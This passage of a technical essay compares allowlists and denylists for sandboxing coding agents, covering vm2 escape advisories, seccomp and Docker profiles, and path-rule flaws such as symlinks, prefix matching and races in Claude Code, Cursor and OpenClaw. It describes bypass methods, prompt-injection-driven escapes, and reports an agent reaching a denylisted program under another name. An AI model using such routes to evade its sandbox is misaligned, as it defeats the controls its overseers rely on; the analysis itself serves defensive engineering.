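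The 53 advisories also vary widely in severity. Some describe code that can take over the application's process without any help from the developer, while others concern a time limit that doesn't work or a way to crash the application. Many apply only if the developer has permitted a particular module. Some also overlap. Three describe closely related mistakes in how vm2 compared an external package's name or path with the developer's allowlist. vm2 checked only for a partial match, so it could admit a package whose name was similar to a permitted one. OffSeq dates the record of one such flaw to 27 September, and the maintainers fixed the flaw in version 3.12.2.

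That was a matching bug, similar to those in Cursor's command checker. Most of the other module advisories are more useful for judging lists, because in those cases vm2 matched the names correctly and the lists still failed.

### Modules missing from the denylist

Before version 3.12.1, vm2's denylist omitted the Node.js module for starting other programs, which is probably the first module most people would think to block. GitLab notes that the denylist already covered other modules that could start programs.

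In their May README, the maintainers wrote that they deliberately let the wildcard permit this module because some developers run code they trust and only want to keep it separate. They warned everyone else not to treat the wildcard as a sandbox. By version 3.12.1 they had evidently decided that the warning wasn't enough and blocked the module. A denylist can omit an operation because its author wanted to keep it available, as Chen and Lin suspected of the developers who left versatile commands off their lists.

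The denylist also missed some modules under a second name. OSV's *CVE-2026-47140* (2026), which has the maximum severity of 10, describes two omissions. One was a promise-based variant of a debugging module that the list already blocked. The maintainers fixed both omissions in version 3.11.4.

Developers who wrote their own exclusions had the same problem. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47139* (2026) describes a developer who permits everything except the eight public modules for network access. Node.js also has internal versions of its web modules under different names, so sandboxed code could still contact other machines and accept connections from them, though it couldn't take over the application this way. Another advisory reports that excluding the file module left a second version available, which sandboxed code could use to write to the disk.

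### New versions of Node.js

The people who write vm2's lists don't control what goes into Node.js. Its developers add modules and functions for ordinary programs, and V8, the engine inside Node.js that runs JavaScript, changes as well. An addition that is harmless in a normal program can give sandboxed code a way out. Several advisories from 2026 tie a flaw to particular versions of Node.js:

| Node.js version | What vm2 had not covered |
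|---|---|
| 22.9 and later | A function that lists the application's calls in progress |
| 24 | An error type that contains other errors |
| 24 and later | A testing module that starts a separate Node.js process |
| 25 | A route through WebAssembly |
| 25.8 | Two internal symbols on data streams |
| 26 | A change in how the engine handles promises |

The Node.js 25 flaw is among the worst of these. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026), it allowed a full escape from vm2 3.10.4 with "zero host cooperation", so the application didn't have to permit or share anything. It scored 9.8, and the maintainers fixed it in version 3.10.5. The attack would have failed against the same copy of vm2 on another version of Node.js. A developer could therefore have tested the sandbox carefully and then lost its protection by updating Node.js, much as users of Python's restricted mode did when Python 2.2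 introduced its new classes.

The symbols in the table show how hard it is to keep a list current. A symbol is a unique value that can name a property in JavaScript. Node.js uses some symbols to decide how its own functions treat an object, so sandboxed code that obtains one may be able to influence the application. Version 3.11.2 of vm2 blocked two of the nine dangerous symbols. The maintainers then blocked every symbol with the family's common prefix, including any that didn't exist yet. This rule was better than a list, but they applied it in only one place. Other checks still used a fixed list of known symbols, and Node.js 25.8.0 exposed two that weren't on it.

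### Fixes that covered only one form of the problem

At least a dozen of the 53 advisories describe a gap in an earlier fix. For example, the description in GitLab's *GHSA-2cm2-m3w5-gp2f* (2026) consists only of a link to an earlier advisory and a statement that it "is not fully patched". The earlier flaw had exposed one of the sandbox's internal variables, and the maintainers finished fixing it in version 3.11.2.

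One vm2 setting needed at least three rounds of fixes. It lets sandboxed code create further sandboxes inside its own, but that code then chooses the inner sandbox's permissions and can give it access to everything. The maintainers made vm2 reject the setting when the developer had also turned off module loading, since the combination makes no sense. An advisory then reported that leaving out the module setting had the same effect but passed the check. The maintainers extended the check to cover a missing setting and other empty values, but a later advisory reported another kind of value that passed. Sandboxed code could exploit these gaps only if the developer had allowed it to create sandboxes. The maintainers now warn developers never to allow this for untrusted code.

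Errors caused more serious trouble. The maintainers had fixed the cleaning of errors in 2023, but one error can contain another, which vm2 must also clean. In May 2026 GitLab's *CVE-2026-26332* (2026) reported an escape through the new error type in Node.js 24. According to a later advisory, vm2 cleaned errors nested inside two error types but ignored an ordinary property where any error can record its cause. The project's documentation had claimed that vm2 already cleaned that property. The maintainers fixed this too, but two further advisories describe ways around the fix.

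The maintainers keep a document that sorts known attacks into categories and sets out numbered principles the code must obey. In early May they fixed one flaw and added the lesson as principle 11. Another advisory soon described a different part of vm2 that broke the same principle. When a principle is added, somebody still has to search the existing code for every place where it applies.

Some fixes blocked particular escapes without removing the weakness they shared. One reporter listed four earlier advisories for escapes that all relied on sandboxed code obtaining the same two functions from the application's side. The reporter complained that "it was never patched" and described another escape that used those functions.

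The maintainers had a similar problem with WebAssembly. According to GitLab, in version 3.11.4 they fixed an escape that depended on a recent feature for connecting WebAssembly code with promises, by removing the two functions that gave access to the feature. In version 3.11.5, someone reached the same weakness through another WebAssembly function on Node.js 26. Removing the two functions was quick and presumably the right first step, but it amounted to adding two entries to a denylist.

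### What permission to use a module includes

vm2's maintainers recommend running untrusted code with a short allowlist, which avoids many of these failures. But vm2 also had serious failures involving modules that developers had deliberately allowed.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-43999* (2026) describes the plainest case. One module, if it was on the allowlist, could load any other module directly into the application, so the rest of the list made no difference. The maintainers' later denylist included that module.

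Other permitted modules act on the whole process. Node.js has several for observing a running program, which developers use to measure performance or follow a request from start to finish. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47141* (2026) describes three that let sandboxed code see data from the application, including its web requests. The modules worked as intended, but sandboxed code runs in the same process as the application, so a module that observes the process observes both. The maintainers added the three modules and a fourth to the denylist. Another advisory then named two more with the same problem, one that reports information about the operating system and one that looks up internet addresses.

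Making a module read-only doesn't help much. vm2's proxies stop sandboxed code from replacing the module's functions, but those functions still run with the application's full authority when the code calls them. For example, a developer might permit the module for encrypted connections so that a plugin can contact a server securely. Recent versions of that module can also change which certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for a website's identity) the process trusts, so the plugin could make the application trust an impostor. The cryptography and database modules can both load compiled code from a file, so a plugin that comes with such a file can use either module to run its own code outside the sandbox.

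In each case the developer wanted to grant one use of a module and had to grant all of them. Let M be the set of modules in the installed version of Node.js, let P(m) be everything that code can do through module m, and let H be the effects the developer wants to prevent. A denylist D works if

P(m) ∩ H = ∅ for every m in M that is not in D

An allowlist A works if

P(m) ∩ H = ∅ for every m in A

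When Node.js gains a module, M grows, which can break the denylist but not the allowlist. When an existing module gains a function, P(m) grows, which can break either. For example, only some versions of Node.js have the function for changing certificate authorities. If a developer checked the module before that function was added and put it on an allowlist, the decision would have been sound at the time but unsafe later.

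So even an allowlist needs maintenance, though much less than a blocklist, because the developer has to follow changes only in the permitted modules rather than in every module that isn't blocked. Smaller permissions would help more. For example, the application could give the plugin a single function that contacts one approved server, instead of a whole module. Hardened JavaScript, a restricted form of the language, is designed for this approach. In vm2, though, the function would still have to cross the sandbox boundary through a proxy, so any flaw in the proxies would put it at risk.

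A developer who permits no modules avoids every failure in this group and most of those caused by missing names. But the Node.js 25 escape and at least one of the Node.js 26 escapes worked against the default VM, which can't load modules, so no module list would have prevented them.

### When the maintainers think vm2 is still suitable

vm2's README opens with a disclaimer that an airtight sandbox inside one process is "extremely difficult" to build because JavaScript has so many ways to get from one object to another. The maintainers expect people to find new bypasses, tell users to install updates promptly and write that vm2 "should not be your only line of defense".

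They also compare vm2 with stronger alternatives, which have their own drawbacks. isolated-vm runs code in a separate instance of V8 with its own memory. It's fast, but its developers now only maintain it, and users have to update V8 themselves. A separate process with limited permissions gives better isolation, but the application has to serialize the data it exchanges with that process. Containers and virtual machines take longer to start and use more resources, and a cloud service that runs the code adds network delays.

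The maintainers think vm2 can still suit a developer who needs untrusted code to work closely with the application's own objects and get results from them immediately. They suggest using it for code from fairly trustworthy sources, such as internal tools or plugins by authors the developer has vetted. They also want the developer to restrict network and file system access separately and accept the remaining risk. For code from completely untrusted sources, they strongly recommend stronger isolation.

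This advice is reasonable and much clearer than the old download page, which described vm2 as a sandbox for untrusted code and added "Securely!" But the feature list in the current README still says that vm2 "runs untrusted code securely in a single process", which contradicts the disclaimer a few paragraphs above it. A developer who skims the features could easily be misled.

By the maintainers' test, vm2 is a poor choice as the main barrier around a coding agent's code. A stranger can use prompt injection to control what the agent writes, and nobody vets each program before it runs. vm2 could still be useful inside a container, for instance to stop a faulty script from changing the application's objects. Code that escaped vm2 could then reach whatever else is in the container, as in n8n's external mode.

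## Linux system-call filters

Linux has only a few hundred system calls, each with its own number, so a list of them should be easier to complete than a list for Python or Node.js. Developers can filter these calls with seccomp, a Linux kernel feature. Docker, the most widely used container software, applies a seccomp allowlist by default, and it works well enough that most users never notice it. But these filters can't distinguish the password file from other files, and denylists of system calls have gaps similar to those in the earlier cases.

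### Why the system call looks like a better place

A system-call filter works the same way however the agent wrote its code. In *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel (2003) called the system-call interface a "compelling boundary" because virtually all of a program's access to files, the network and other sensitive resources goes through it.

Filtering system calls also avoids the parsing problems that Cursor and Roo Code had, because the shell has already interpreted the command by the time a system call reaches the kernel, and each call requests one specific operation.

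### How seccomp checks a call

Seccomp has a strict mode that permits only four calls, which let a program read and write files it already has open, return from a signal handler and exit. This mode suits a program that only does arithmetic on untrusted data. A test suite would fail as soon as it tried to open a file, so most sandboxes use the more flexible filter mode, described in the Linux manual page *seccomp(2)*.

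A process, usually the one about to launch the untrusted program, gives the kernel a short filter program. The process normally has to give up the ability to gain privileges first. Otherwise an attacker could put a misleading filter on a privileged program and, for example, make the program's attempt to drop its privileges appear to succeed when it had failed.

Once a process installs a filter, the kernel runs it before every system call the process makes. The filter receives the call's number, the type of processor interface in use, the address of the instruction that made the call and up to six arguments. Its return value determines whether the kernel allows the call, allows and logs it, refuses it with an error code, refers it to a supervising program or kills the process. If a process has several filters, the kernel applies the strictest result.

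Child processes inherit the filters, which also stay in place when a process starts a different program. An agent's test suite therefore can't escape them by launching another program. The main weakness of rules on command text was that they didn't prevent this.

### What the filter can't read

Some system-call arguments are plain numbers, but a file name is too long to pass that way, so the program stores the name in its memory and passes the address. A seccomp filter can check the address but can't read the name stored there. In the failing-test example, the requests to open the test and the password file differ only in that address, so the filter can't block one without blocking the other.

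The kernel's developers had a good reason for this limit. If a checker approves a file name, another part of the same program may be able to change the name before the kernel uses it. Garfinkel's team had this problem with Janus, a sandbox that checked system calls against a policy. They solved it by first copying the arguments into kernel memory, where the program couldn't alter them, and this took up about a quarter of Janus's kernel code. Seccomp filters avoid the problem because they can't read the memory an address points to. Linux 5.13 later added Landlock, a separate feature that restricts access to files. Brindus, in *seccomp*, says it was added because seccomp filters can't read file names.

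The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." It describes seccomp as a tool that sandbox developers can use to reduce how much of the kernel a program can reach. This helps because any call may contain a bug, and a program can't exploit a bug in a call it can't make. Datadog gives the example of CVE-2022-0185, a kernel flaw whose exploit depended on a call that Docker's default filter blocks.

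### Garfinkel's indirect paths

Janus could read file names, so it could enforce much more specific rules than seccomp. It still had security holes, and Garfinkel traced several to operations nobody had thought of.

In one case, Janus recorded the type of each network connection when a program created it, and consulted that record later. The programmers had overlooked a call that could change which connection a number referred to, so the record could be wrong. Although they were experienced Unix programmers and several other people read the code, the mistake lasted for years, until a rewrite. Garfinkel's team could have made Janus track the missing calls, but they thought it more robust to get the connection's type from the kernel each time.

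Garfinkel also lists ways to affect files without using the obvious file calls. A program that can't open any file can still create one by crashing, because the system may save a copy of its memory to a file. One process can hand an open file to another. A background service with wider access may fetch information for a program that isn't allowed to read it directly. Garfinkel concluded that a large part of the difficulty was "simply knowing all of the side effects" of such a complicated interface. Stinner had the same problem inside Python, with the links between objects.

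### Why a denylist of calls is still weak

The seccomp manual strongly recommends using an allowlist wherever possible because it is "more robust and simple". A denylist needs an update whenever Linux gains a potentially dangerous call, or a dangerous option for an existing one. A program can also often write the same value in another form that the denylist doesn't match. On common processors, for instance, one call can have more than one number, so a program can get past a denylist that includes only the usual number by using another. An allowlist blocks that other number because it blocks every number it doesn't include.

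Linux also has groups of calls that do nearly the same job. For example, two calls load a new kernel, and Docker describes the second as a "sister" of the first with slightly different arguments. Changing an old call can easily break programs that use it, so the kernel's developers tend to keep it and add a new one.

Programmers often don't know which system calls their ordinary programs make. They use functions in the C library, the standard layer between programs and the kernel, and the library chooses the call. In version 2.26 of glibc, the usual C library on Linux, the function for opening a file switched from `open` to a newer call, `openat`. After that update, a denylist that blocked only `open` would have stopped working on most programs without an error, while an allowlist that permitted `open` but not `openat` would have broken those programs immediately.

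The manual's sample filter isn't quite consistent with the manual's advice. It is a denylist with one entry, and it needs an extra check that, according to a comment in the code, only denylists require.

### What happens when Linux adds a call

Docker says its default profile, an allowlist, blocks "around 44 system calls out of 300+". If Linux had exactly 300 calls, the profile would permit 256. A denylist of the 44 blocked calls would permit the same 256, so the two lists would be equally strict when first written.

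Between versions 5.12 and 5.16, released from April 2021 to January 2022, Linux gained five system calls that weren't in Docker's profile. Lukic (2022) reviewed them and decided that any container could use three, while the other two should require an administrator's privilege. The table shows how each kind of list would have handled these calls in an ordinary container.

| Stage | Calls in Linux | Denylist permits | Allowlist permits |
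|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new calls | 300 | 256 | 256 |
| After Linux adds five | 305 | 261 | 256 |
| After the review | 305 | 259 | 259 |

Both lists permit the same calls after two additions to the denylist or three to the allowlist, but they behave differently until they are updated. Docker's 20.10 series didn't get the update until August 2022, between 7 and 16 months after the calls first appeared. During that time, the denylist would have permitted a new call for managing disk quotas, although it already blocked the older call for the same job. The allowlist would have blocked three harmless calls, and programs that needed them would have failed or used something slower.

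In this case the denylist's gap would have done little harm, because the kernel itself reserves the two sensitive calls for administrators. The numbers are also approximate. The figure of 44 already appeared in Docker's documentation for version 1.12, about a decade ago. The current documentation lists 55 calls that the profile blocks or restricts, in a table described as incomplete.

Someone has to review each batch of new system calls. Cormack's *Add new syscalls in libseccomp 2.3.0 to seccomp default profile* describes an earlier review that admitted two calls and left out a third, which lets programs manage some of their own memory. An allowlist still requires these reviews, but when one is late, the result is a broken program instead of an exposed container.

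### The denylist inside Docker's allowlist

A permitted call can still do too much, so Docker also restricts the arguments of some calls. One of these calls creates a socket, an endpoint through which programs communicate. Linux has many families of socket, including some for internet traffic, some for communication between programs on the same machine and some for more obscure purposes. Until spring 2026, Docker's profile used a denylist for these families, which permitted all of them except the one that connects virtual machines to their host.

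On 29 April 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw in the socket family that gives programs access to the kernel's cryptography. According to Docker (2026), it affected kernels going back to 2017, and code in one container could use it to tamper with files that the host and other containers were using. Docker added the socket family to its blocklist two days later, in version 29.4.2.

This wasn't enough, because Linux has an older call, socketcall, that performs many different socket operations. It reads their arguments from memory, where a seccomp filter can't read them. Docker therefore blocked socketcall, assuming that only very old programs still needed it. That broke networking for many 32-bit programs, including a tool for running game servers.

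Version 29.4.3 followed on 6 May. It unblocked socketcall and moved the main rule into AppArmor and SELinux, two security systems that can check a socket when the kernel creates it, whichever call the program used. This is a much better place for the rule, but a host with neither system still has the gap, and Docker notes that the SELinux protection works only if an administrator turns on a setting that is off by default. Docker told users that only a kernel update would fix the flaw itself.

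Docker's developers had known about socketcall for years. In 2017 they tried a stricter rule that permitted five socket families and refused all others, including the one behind Copy Fail. According to Moby, the open-source project behind Docker, they withdrew the rule when someone pointed out that programs could bypass it with socketcall. As a result, programs could still open the Copy Fail socket family directly as well.

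The list has kept growing. In September 2026, Docker closed the socketcall route to the first family it had blocked. In November, it blocked a group of obsolete families, according to the Docker Engine release notes.

### Google and Docker restrict io_uring

A newer interface, io_uring, also puts many operations behind a few calls. A program writes its requests into a queue in memory that it shares with the kernel, and the kernel carries them out. This is faster than making a separate call for each request, but a seccomp filter checks only the calls that set up and run the queue. Lix, a package manager that builds software in a sandbox, blocked io_uring because its filter couldn't allow some of the queued operations and block others. The same set of changes switched the filter to an allowlist.

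Google restricted io_uring mainly because of its bugs. The company pays researchers for Linux kernel exploits, and had paid out $1.8 million by June 2023. *Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring* (Koczka, 2023) reports that 60% of the past year's submissions exploited io_uring, and that these exploits had earned researchers around $1 million. Every submission that got past Google's experimental defences also used io_uring.

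The 60% figure suggests that removing io_uring would make an attacker's job considerably harder. It doesn't show that io_uring contained most of the kernel's bugs, because researchers looking for a reward choose the easiest target. Google disabled io_uring on ChromeOS and its production servers, used a seccomp filter to keep Android apps from reaching it, and was still considering what to do about one of its cloud services. Koczka praised the io_uring developers for fixing problems quickly, but wrote that Google considered io_uring safe "only for use by trusted components".

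Docker's allowlist once permitted io_uring. A reader commenting on LWN's *Operations restrictions for io_uring* (2020) noticed this, and another replied that it didn't really change the security policy but might need review as io_uring gained features. Docker later removed io_uring's three system calls from the allowlist, explaining that attackers could exploit io_uring vulnerabilities to break out of containers. Allowing io_uring may have been reasonable at first, but the interface kept growing, as did the modules on vm2 users' allowlists.

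In *io_uring is blocked by the default seccomp profile*, a user of Docker 25 complained in March 2024 that the profile blocked io_uring but allowed Linux's older interface for the same kind of work. Users who need io_uring can supply their own profile, but they then have to allow the whole interface.

### How clone3 broke programs in containers

The best-known failure of Docker's allowlist involved clone3, a Linux call for creating processes and threads. (A thread is a strand of work inside a process, and many programs can't run without several.) In August 2021, glibc 2.34 began trying clone3 before the older call, clone. If the kernel returned an error meaning that clone3 didn't exist, glibc would use clone instead.

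Docker's profile didn't list clone3, so the filter blocked it. The filter returned "operation not permitted" instead of the error for a nonexistent call, so glibc treated this as a real failure and gave up. As a result, programs in containers based on new releases of Fedora and Ubuntu couldn't start threads, though nothing was wrong with the programs or the kernel.

Adding clone3 to the allowlist would have fixed the symptom but weakened the container. Docker lets ordinary containers call clone, but not with the options that create new namespaces, which are separate views of the system's resources. The filter can check these options in a clone call because they are passed as a plain number. clone3 passes them in memory, which the filter can't read, so allowing clone3 would have meant allowing all of them.

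Docker's developers instead made the filter return the error for a system call that doesn't exist when a program called clone3. The library then fell back to clone, whose options the filter could check as before. Van Stijn explains that this was possible because the profile format had gained a field that sets the error code for each call. The change didn't weaken protection, since the filter blocks clone3 with either error code.

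The program that starts Docker's containers, runc, already had a safeguard against this kind of breakage. It returned "no such call" for any call numbered higher than every call in the profile, on the assumption that such a call was newer than the profile. The safeguard missed clone3 because the profile already included calls with higher numbers.

Docker still returns "operation not permitted" for blocked calls by default, a choice Campos made explicit in *seccomp*. A profile that AlmaLinux distributes for other container tools returns "no such call" for every call it doesn't list. That should prevent more of these breakages, because programs often have a fallback for older kernels that lack a call. It could also confuse a developer whose program reports that a call is missing from a kernel that has it.

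Garfinkel warned in 2003 that refusing a system call can make a program misbehave. Some programs kept retrying the refused call forever. Others ignored the error when a sandbox stopped them from giving up their privileges, and kept running with privileges they should have dropped. A refusal is safe only if the program handles it sensibly, so anyone who writes an allowlist has to test it with real programs.

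### How coding agents use seccomp

OpenAI's Codex uses seccomp mainly to control the network. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes a Linux sandbox that used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block network calls. The Linux sandbox now relies mainly on bubblewrap, a tool that gives a program its own restricted view of the system, and OpenAI tells Linux users to install it first. OpenAI says the sandbox's limits also apply to every process that a command starts.

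*Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) lists three network settings. One disconnects the command from the network, and another leaves access unrestricted. The third uses a seccomp filter to block calls that make connections and send data, so traffic has to go through a proxy that Codex supervises. This filter is a denylist because it blocks specific network calls and allows the rest.

Cursor's Linux sandbox uses Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block system calls that Cursor considers unsafe. Claude Code's sandbox uses seccomp only to stop programs from creating the sockets that connect processes on the same machine. Both seccomp filters are denylists. An agent that runs in an ordinary Docker container is restricted by Docker's allowlist of system calls, unless someone has turned it off.

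The agents' developers had reasons to ignore the manual's advice. A coding agent has to run compilers, debuggers and whatever else a project needs, on kernels and C libraries that the vendor doesn't choose, and an incomplete allowlist could break any of these programs. Docker has had years of bug reports to help it find entries missing from its allowlist. The agents' denylists also don't have to protect files, as Cursor's old command list did, because bubblewrap or Landlock does that.

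The risk from a missed call in Codex depends on the network setting. When the command has no network, a call missing from the filter has nothing to connect to. In the proxy setting, Codex relies more on the filter, and a missing entry could let a program send data without going through the proxy. OpenAI could make that setting safer by adopting Docker's approach, which is to keep a broad allowlist of calls and return a "no such call" error for anything new. Many programs would then fall back to an older call that the filter already covers.

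## File-path rules

A path rule names a file, so it can single out the password file, which a system-call filter can't do. But a path is only one name for a file, and the same file can have many. Claude Code, Cursor and other agents have all had flaws in which a rule covered one name for a file and missed another.

### One file, several names

Linux stores a file's permissions and the location of its contents in a record called an inode. A folder is a list that matches names to inodes. To open a file, the kernel starts at a folder and looks up each part of the path in turn, which is called path resolution. Different paths can lead to the same inode.

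A relative path starts from the program's current folder, so the same text can refer to different files in different places. Two dots in a path mean the folder above. Paths in rules can also be relative. Anthropic explains that when a Claude Code rule begins with a single slash, the software reads it relative to a folder that depends on where the developer saved the rule, even though it looks like a full path from the top of the disk. A rule against reading `/secrets` in a developer's personal settings therefore protects a folder inside Claude Code's own configuration and doesn't protect the project's secrets.

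A symbolic link is a file that contains another path, which the kernel follows automatically. A hard link is a second folder entry for the same inode, equivalent to the first. Windows and macOS normally ignore letter case in file names, so several spellings lead to the same file. A bind mount makes an existing folder appear at a second path.

Write f(p, t) for the file that path p leads to at time t. A denylist contains paths, but its author wants to protect files. It fails if

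f(p, t) = f(q, t)

for a path p that is on the list and a path q that isn't. The file behind a single path can also change, so that f(p, t₁) ≠ f(p, t₂). A path may then lead to a harmless file during the check and to the password file a moment later.

### Comparing text before resolving the path

The simplest mistake is to compare the requested path with the rule as text. UT Austin's course slides give the example of a path that appears to be inside the repository but goes through a link to a payroll file outside it. The standard fix is to resolve any links in the path before comparing it with the rule. Anthropic gives the same instruction for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, because a link in an authorised folder can otherwise lead out of that folder.

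Claude Code's deny rules needed at least three fixes of this kind. According to MITRE's *Claude Code* (2025), versions before 1.0.120 ignored symbolic links, so the agent could read a forbidden file through a link it had access to. Anthropic fixed this by October 2025. Four months later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) described what looks like the same flaw in every version before 2.1.7, and Anthropic fixed that too. The first fix may have missed a case, or a later change may have undone it.

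The third gap involved the paths in deny rules. If a developer wrote a rule using the path of a linked folder, versions before 2.1.268 didn't apply it when the agent used the folder's real path. The checker has to resolve the path in the rule as well as the path in the request.

Claude Code now checks both the requested path and the file it leads to. A deny rule applies if either one matches, but an allow rule applies only if both do. If Claude Code can't work out where a path leads, its file tools refuse the operation.

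Cursor made a similar mistake with letter case. It protected some of its own configuration files by name, but the check was case-sensitive. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59944*, an attacker could use prompt injection to change those files on a system that ignores case, and could then run code on the machine. NVD's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025) classifies the flaw as "Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity". The security company Lakera reports that Cursor fixed it in version 1.7 by normalising paths and ignoring case when comparing them. Ignoring case is safe for a denylist even on Linux, where file names are case-sensitive, because it can only block too much, but it could make an allowlist permit too much.

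Resolving a path removes symbolic links and relative parts, but a file can still have more than one resolved path. This happens when it has several hard links or is reachable through both locations of a bind mount. To recognise that such paths lead to the same file, a checker has to compare the files themselves, for example by inode number and file system.

### Prefixes without a boundary

If an agent may use only the folder `/work/app`, a checker that tests whether a path begins with those characters will also accept `/work/app-old`, which is a different folder.

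The repair is to compare whole components, the parts between the slashes. Let the permitted folder have components r₁, …, rₘ and the resolved path p₁, …, pₙ. The path is inside the folder if

m ≤ n and pᵢ = rᵢ for every i from 1 to m

In the example, the second components are `app` and `app-old`, so the comparison fails as it should.

According to NVD's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), Claude Code made this mistake in versions before 0.2.111 and could reach files outside the working folder. An attacker had to find or create a neighbouring folder whose name began with the right letters, and also get untrusted text into the model's context. The flaw had a severity score of 7.7 out of 10, and Anthropic fixed it.

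A month earlier, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) had described the same error in a file server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. The server also followed links out of permitted folders, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025). Its maintainers fixed both flaws in one release. The server was a reference implementation, so other developers may well have copied it.

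The prefix errors were failures of allowlists. The developer had named the right folder, and the checker let in its neighbour.

### Names that change after the check

Even a correctly resolved path can lead somewhere else by the time a program uses it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, or a race. Suppose the checker approves a path that leads to a harmless file. If another process then replaces that file with a link, the program opens whatever the link points to. The designers of Janus had to guard against a similar trick when they checked system-call arguments.

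The standard fix is to open the file first, then check and use that open file. The kernel gives the program a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file. The descriptor keeps referring to the same file even if someone renames it or puts something else at its old path.

This is harder for some operations than for others. A program can't open a folder that doesn't exist yet, and removing a file means deleting a name from a folder, so the usual answer is to keep the parent folder open and make the change relative to that. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, already had defences based on file descriptors, but according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41338* (2026), it still checked first and acted later when it applied a patch, removed a file or created a folder. OpenClaw's maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.3.31. OSV's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026) then described a more serious race, with a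 score of 8.4, that could redirect writes outside the permitted folder. The maintainers fixed it in version 2026.4.22.

When Claude Code's file tools open an approved file, they confirm that its path still leads to the location the permission check approved. This narrows the gap between approval and opening, but closes it only if the tool examines the open file rather than looking up the name again.

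Coding agents also have a slower version of the problem. An agent may read a file and act on what it read several steps later, which gives the file minutes to change rather than a fraction of a second. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) tested three defenses on a new benchmark of 66 realistic tasks: rewriting prompts, monitoring files and other external state for changes, and combining tools to shorten the gap between a check and the action that depends on it. Together, they reduced the rate of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only two papers on this problem: *Mind the Gap* and one that found the same race in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its action.

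### File tools and the programs an agent runs

Even a perfect path check covers only the operations that go through it. A Claude Code rule against reading the password file doesn't stop a test from opening the file directly, because Claude Code applies the rule inside its own process, and the kernel, which handles the test's request, doesn't enforce it.

Claude Code looks for file names in the text of the shell commands it recognises, including files used for input or output redirection. This has the same problems as command-text rules. Anthropic warns in its current documentation that a rule also misses a command that searches a whole folder without naming the file.

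Claude Code's sandbox has the opposite gap, because it covers the test suite but not the built-in file tools. Anthropic notes that a read restriction in the sandbox settings doesn't stop the Read tool. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* says the most common mistake is assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

Claude Code adds the paths in its Read deny rules to the sandbox's configuration, so when the sandbox is on, one rule stops both the Read tool and the test suite from reading the password file. The sandbox is off by default, however, and without it, the rule still blocks the Read tool but not the test suite.

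The two routes have also combined to cause an escape. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-39861*, a sandboxed command could create a link pointing outside the workspace, and Claude Code's unsandboxed process would follow that link when it later wrote a file. Neither the command nor the process could write outside the workspace alone. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.64, and the current Edit and Write tools refuse to write to a path that is itself a link.

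Links can also mislead the person approving a change. In July 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* reported that the assistants shared a flaw: a developer could approve a change to one file while a link sent it to another. Claude Code's approval prompt now names the real destination when a write would follow a link out of the workspace.

### Rules on names and rules on objects

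The kernel can enforce file rules on every program, whichever tool started it. AppArmor, a long-established Linux security system, does this with rules based on paths. Its profile for a program lists the files and folders that the program may use. The kernel resolves the path in each request before AppArmor checks it, so symbolic links and relative paths don't get around the rules. Hard links and bind mounts still can, so AppArmor also has rules about which programs may create them.

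SELinux stores a label with each file's inode, and its policy specifies which programs may use files with which labels. Renaming a file doesn't change its label, and all hard links to a file share the same label.

Path rules have an advantage over labels when a program replaces a file. Many editors save a document by writing a new file and moving it over the old one. An AppArmor rule still covers the new file because the path is the same. SELinux goes by the file's label, and a new file typically takes its label from the folder. If the password file had a special label, the new version may lack that label until an administrator restores it.

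Cursor uses Landlock for its Linux sandbox. A program opens a folder and attaches a rule that grants certain kinds of access to everything beneath it. In the example from Debian's copy of the kernel guide, a single rule allows reading under one system folder, and Landlock refuses writing because no rule grants it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock LSM*, rules attach to kernel objects such as inodes, so changing what the folder's name refers to doesn't redirect the rule. If a restricted program passes an open file to an unrestricted one, the limits on that file still apply.

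Bind mounts cause less trouble for Landlock because both locations contain the same files. A developer can attach the rule through either path, according to the copy of the guide in the android-kvm repository. This doesn't apply to OverlayFS, a file system that merges several folders into one view.

Landlock is poorly suited to making exceptions. Within one set of rules, access to a file is allowed if any rule grants it for the file itself or for a folder above it. If the developer in the failing-test example grants access to the whole repository, the agent can read the password file, and no narrower rule in that set can block it. To protect the passwords, the developer has to grant access to the source and test folders separately or keep the passwords outside the repository. Moving them outside also helps with a sandbox that mounts only the workspace.

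### Blocking by content

In March 2026, Ona (2026), which sells environments for coding agents, reported that Claude Code had reached a program on its denylist under another name. Ona responded with Veto, a product that identifies a program by its SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Renaming, copying or linking to the program doesn't change the hash, so the kernel can still block it. Ona contrasts Veto with tools that identify programs by path, such as AppArmor. It also puts seccomp in that group, although a seccomp filter can't read paths.

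Veto deals with the problem of names, but it is still a denylist. If h(x) is the hash of program x and D is the list of forbidden hashes, it blocks x only if

h(x) ∈ D

Changing a single byte of a program will almost certainly change its hash, so the next release of a forbidden program needs a new entry even if it behaves identically. Every other program with the same effect also needs an entry, which could mean hundreds of entries for reading a file, based on Chen and Lin's figures. A coding agent can also write a new program, whose hash can't already be on any list. Ona acknowledged that its agent also found a way to run the blocked program in a way that Veto didn't check, and said it would extend the product.

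The three kinds of deny rule fail at different moments:

| What happens to the file | Rule on the path | Rule on a label | Rule on the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone renames it | Stops working | Still works | Still works |
| Someone adds a hard link | Misses the new name | Still works | Still works |
| Another program copies it | Misses the copy | Usually misses the copy | Covers the copy |
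| Someone edits it in place | Still works | Still works | Stops working |
| A new version replaces it | Still works | May stop working | Stops working |

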